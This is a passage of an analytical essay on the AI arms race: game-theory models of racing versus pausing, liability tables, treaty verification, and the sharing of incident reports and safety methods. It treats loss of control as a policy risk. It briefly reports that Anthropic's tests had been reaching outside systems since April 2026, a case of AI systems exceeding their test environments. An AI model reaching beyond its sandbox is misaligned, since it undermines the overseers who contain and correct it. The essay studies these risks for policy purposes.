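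The paper's arguments about the other two dangers, loss of control and concentrated power, are also less complete than it suggests. Katzke and Futerman show why a decisive advantage would make loss of control more likely, but they take no position on how likely it is. An increase from 0.1% to 1% might not deter a government that greatly feared its rival. The danger of concentrated power is a strong objection for anyone who wants to race to protect democracy. It is a weaker objection for the governments described in the paper's second assumption, which care most about survival and could survive as dictatorships.

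### The case for a lead

The best reply from those who favour racing is that a leader has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to spend extra time on alignment, then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. On this view, a country that held back while its rival raced would have neither the time nor the influence to do so.

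*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game theory paper that argues for a moratorium on superintelligence, gives this reply some support. It models two states that can each race or pause. Racing is faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Pausing is completely safe. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states. The last three columns show how bad losing control has to be, where 1 means as bad as a safe victory is good.

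| How much the winner takes | Role of chance | Racing is always best | Pausing is best if the other pauses | Pausing is always best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | Small | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Everything | Larger | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 70% | Small | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time if both are equally careful. With the values in the first row, the leader does best to pause even if the other state races. The laggard will race unless losing control is about four times as bad as winning is good, but it overtakes the leader only 19% of the time. In this model, the large lead therefore reduces the total chance of catastrophe to about 3%, compared with 15% when two equal states race.

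Such a lead is hard to get. The American lead over China is a matter of months, and widening it would mean racing from near equality, where the model predicts the most danger. The model also leaves out war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking first. It adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. A lead improves safety only if the leader chooses to give some of it up to take precautions. Anthropic arguably did so when it held back Mythos for four months, but that was one company's decision, not a government's.

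The paper leaves open whether China would attack. It describes a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless data centres as hard to imagine. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the temptation to attack would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan also supplies much of the world's advanced chips, and the two countries might fight over it anyway.

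Roussel and colleagues mainly conclude that a pause can serve a state's own interest if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough. Their "moratorium" is closer to pacing than to a ban, because in the formulas one of the two states still builds superintelligence, only safely. The model also shows how an error about the prize could start a race. If losing control is 1.2 times as bad as winning is good and the winner takes 70% of the prize, two equal states can pause together, but they race if both wrongly believe that the winner takes everything.

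Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite expert warnings, polls, and official steps such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, which 28 countries signed in 2023. But Donald Trump has revoked another step they cite, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and voters' fears don't necessarily become policy. Root finds that adding accumulating existential risks to his game could make cooperation possible, though other additions, such as sudden "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes, make the rivalry worse.

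Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, the "triple risk" paper and Roussel and colleagues' preprint, so the papers' agreement shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. Two of his co-authors on the preprint are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither connection affects the mathematics.

### Whether a faster arrival would be safer

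The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how capable their rivals are or how they would react to pressure, so they assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and reasonably open path to AGI would shorten it. AGI could then help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

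Brundage argues that speed itself is the problem. He observes that companies used to hold some finished models for many months, whereas by 2025 outside testing typically took days or weeks. He concedes that more mature safety processes explain part of the change, but they don't explain why companies kept releasing models with faults they could easily have known about. Anthropic's long delay of Mythos shows that the trend can reverse. Still, Brundage supports the link between haste and carelessness with observed behaviour, while Kreps relies mainly on an analogy and a technology that doesn't exist yet.

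The disagreement is about whether rushing through the uncertain period would raise the yearly risk enough to cancel the benefit of shortening it. In a hypothetical case, a 2% yearly risk of a disastrous miscalculation gives a total risk of 33% over 20 years, but only 10% over five. If haste raised the yearly risk to 8%, the five-year total would be 34%, so shortening the period would not reduce the risk.

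Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, a range that includes the large expert survey's median of 2047 but is much longer than Amodei expects. If he is right, there is little room to shorten the period of uncertainty. She also assumes that governments can observe test results and the scale of training, and much of the calming effect in her argument comes from this openness. But racing tends to produce secrecy, as she partly recognises when she says that a country that opens up alone could put itself at a disadvantage. Satellite photographs corrected the error behind the missile gap, which building missiles faster would not have done.

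### Matching the remedy to the cause

When companies race because of their incentives, governments can change what they gain or lose by racing, but when false beliefs are the cause, somebody has to correct those beliefs. The first section's example of a developer that can release a model now or test it first shows what happens when a government picks the wrong remedy. Suppose society loses 3,000 in a disaster, but the developer loses only 400 unless the law makes it liable for the rest. The true risk of disaster without tests is 5%.

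| The developer's belief and liability | Value to it of releasing now | Value to it of testing first | Its choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the risk is 5%, loses 400 | 75 | 60 | Releases |
| Knows the risk is 5%, loses 3,000 | −55 | 57 | Tests |
| Believes the risk is 0.5%, loses 3,000 | 85 | 57 | Releases |

Liability changes the decision of the developer that knows the risk, but not of the one that underestimates it. If an outside evaluator proved to the second developer that the risk was 5%, that developer would change its decision only if it were also liable. Liability is also limited by what a company owns, so it works better for accidents like those of 2026 than for a disaster that would kill everyone who could sue.

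The 1972 treaty on biological weapons was an incomplete remedy because it was binding but had no inspections. Soviet leaders broke it, perhaps because they feared the Americans would cheat, or perhaps to please their own military and industry. Inspections could have helped in either case, by easing that fear or by making Soviet violations more likely to be discovered.

Verification is useful whether the AI race is a stag hunt, where it can reassure each side enough to stop, or a prisoner's dilemma, where it makes it possible to punish cheating. Outside evaluators can similarly correct a company's estimate of its own risk and give regulators evidence to enforce rules. The auditors required by the White House Accord could correct these estimates.

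Experts disagree about how well governments could verify an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe theorise that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. In the Perry World House collection, they conclude that AI meets neither condition, because inspectors would have to look into too many military and industrial secrets. Katzke and Futerman apply the same theory to superintelligence and are hopeful, because a project to build it would need enormous, recognisable data centres and nothing would depend on it yet. Their view would be more convincing if companies built superintelligence separately from their ordinary products. If each commercial model is a step towards it, Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems more justified.

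Vaynman and Volpe suggest a more modest arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware. Companies might join for access to government contracts. The cartel could help rivals mistake fewer civilian projects for weapons, though it wouldn't slow the race to AGI.

Having fewer competitors could also help under either diagnosis. It reduces the pressure to neglect safety in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. It also leaves fewer developers who might badly underestimate the danger, which is the concern behind the unilateralist's curse. But merging the American companies into one would concentrate power, and China might see it as a Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman also point out that a centralised project is easier to destroy in a single attack.

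Shared incident reports mainly address false beliefs. Anthropic's tests had been reaching outside systems since April 2026. If the company had noticed at once and told its rivals, OpenAI might have checked its own test environment before July. Talks between governments could also address false beliefs about accidents that cross borders, by giving officials a way to explain what happened. Mueller recommends such talks and better methods of tracing attacks, which he considers useful whatever else a country does to deter its rivals.

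*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* proposes that countries share their safety methods even if they agree on nothing else, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could likewise share an alignment method without first trusting its rival. The comparison works best for methods that are easy to adopt, because a lock on a warhead doesn't slow the missile. In a close race, perhaps few developers would adopt a safety method that added six months to training.
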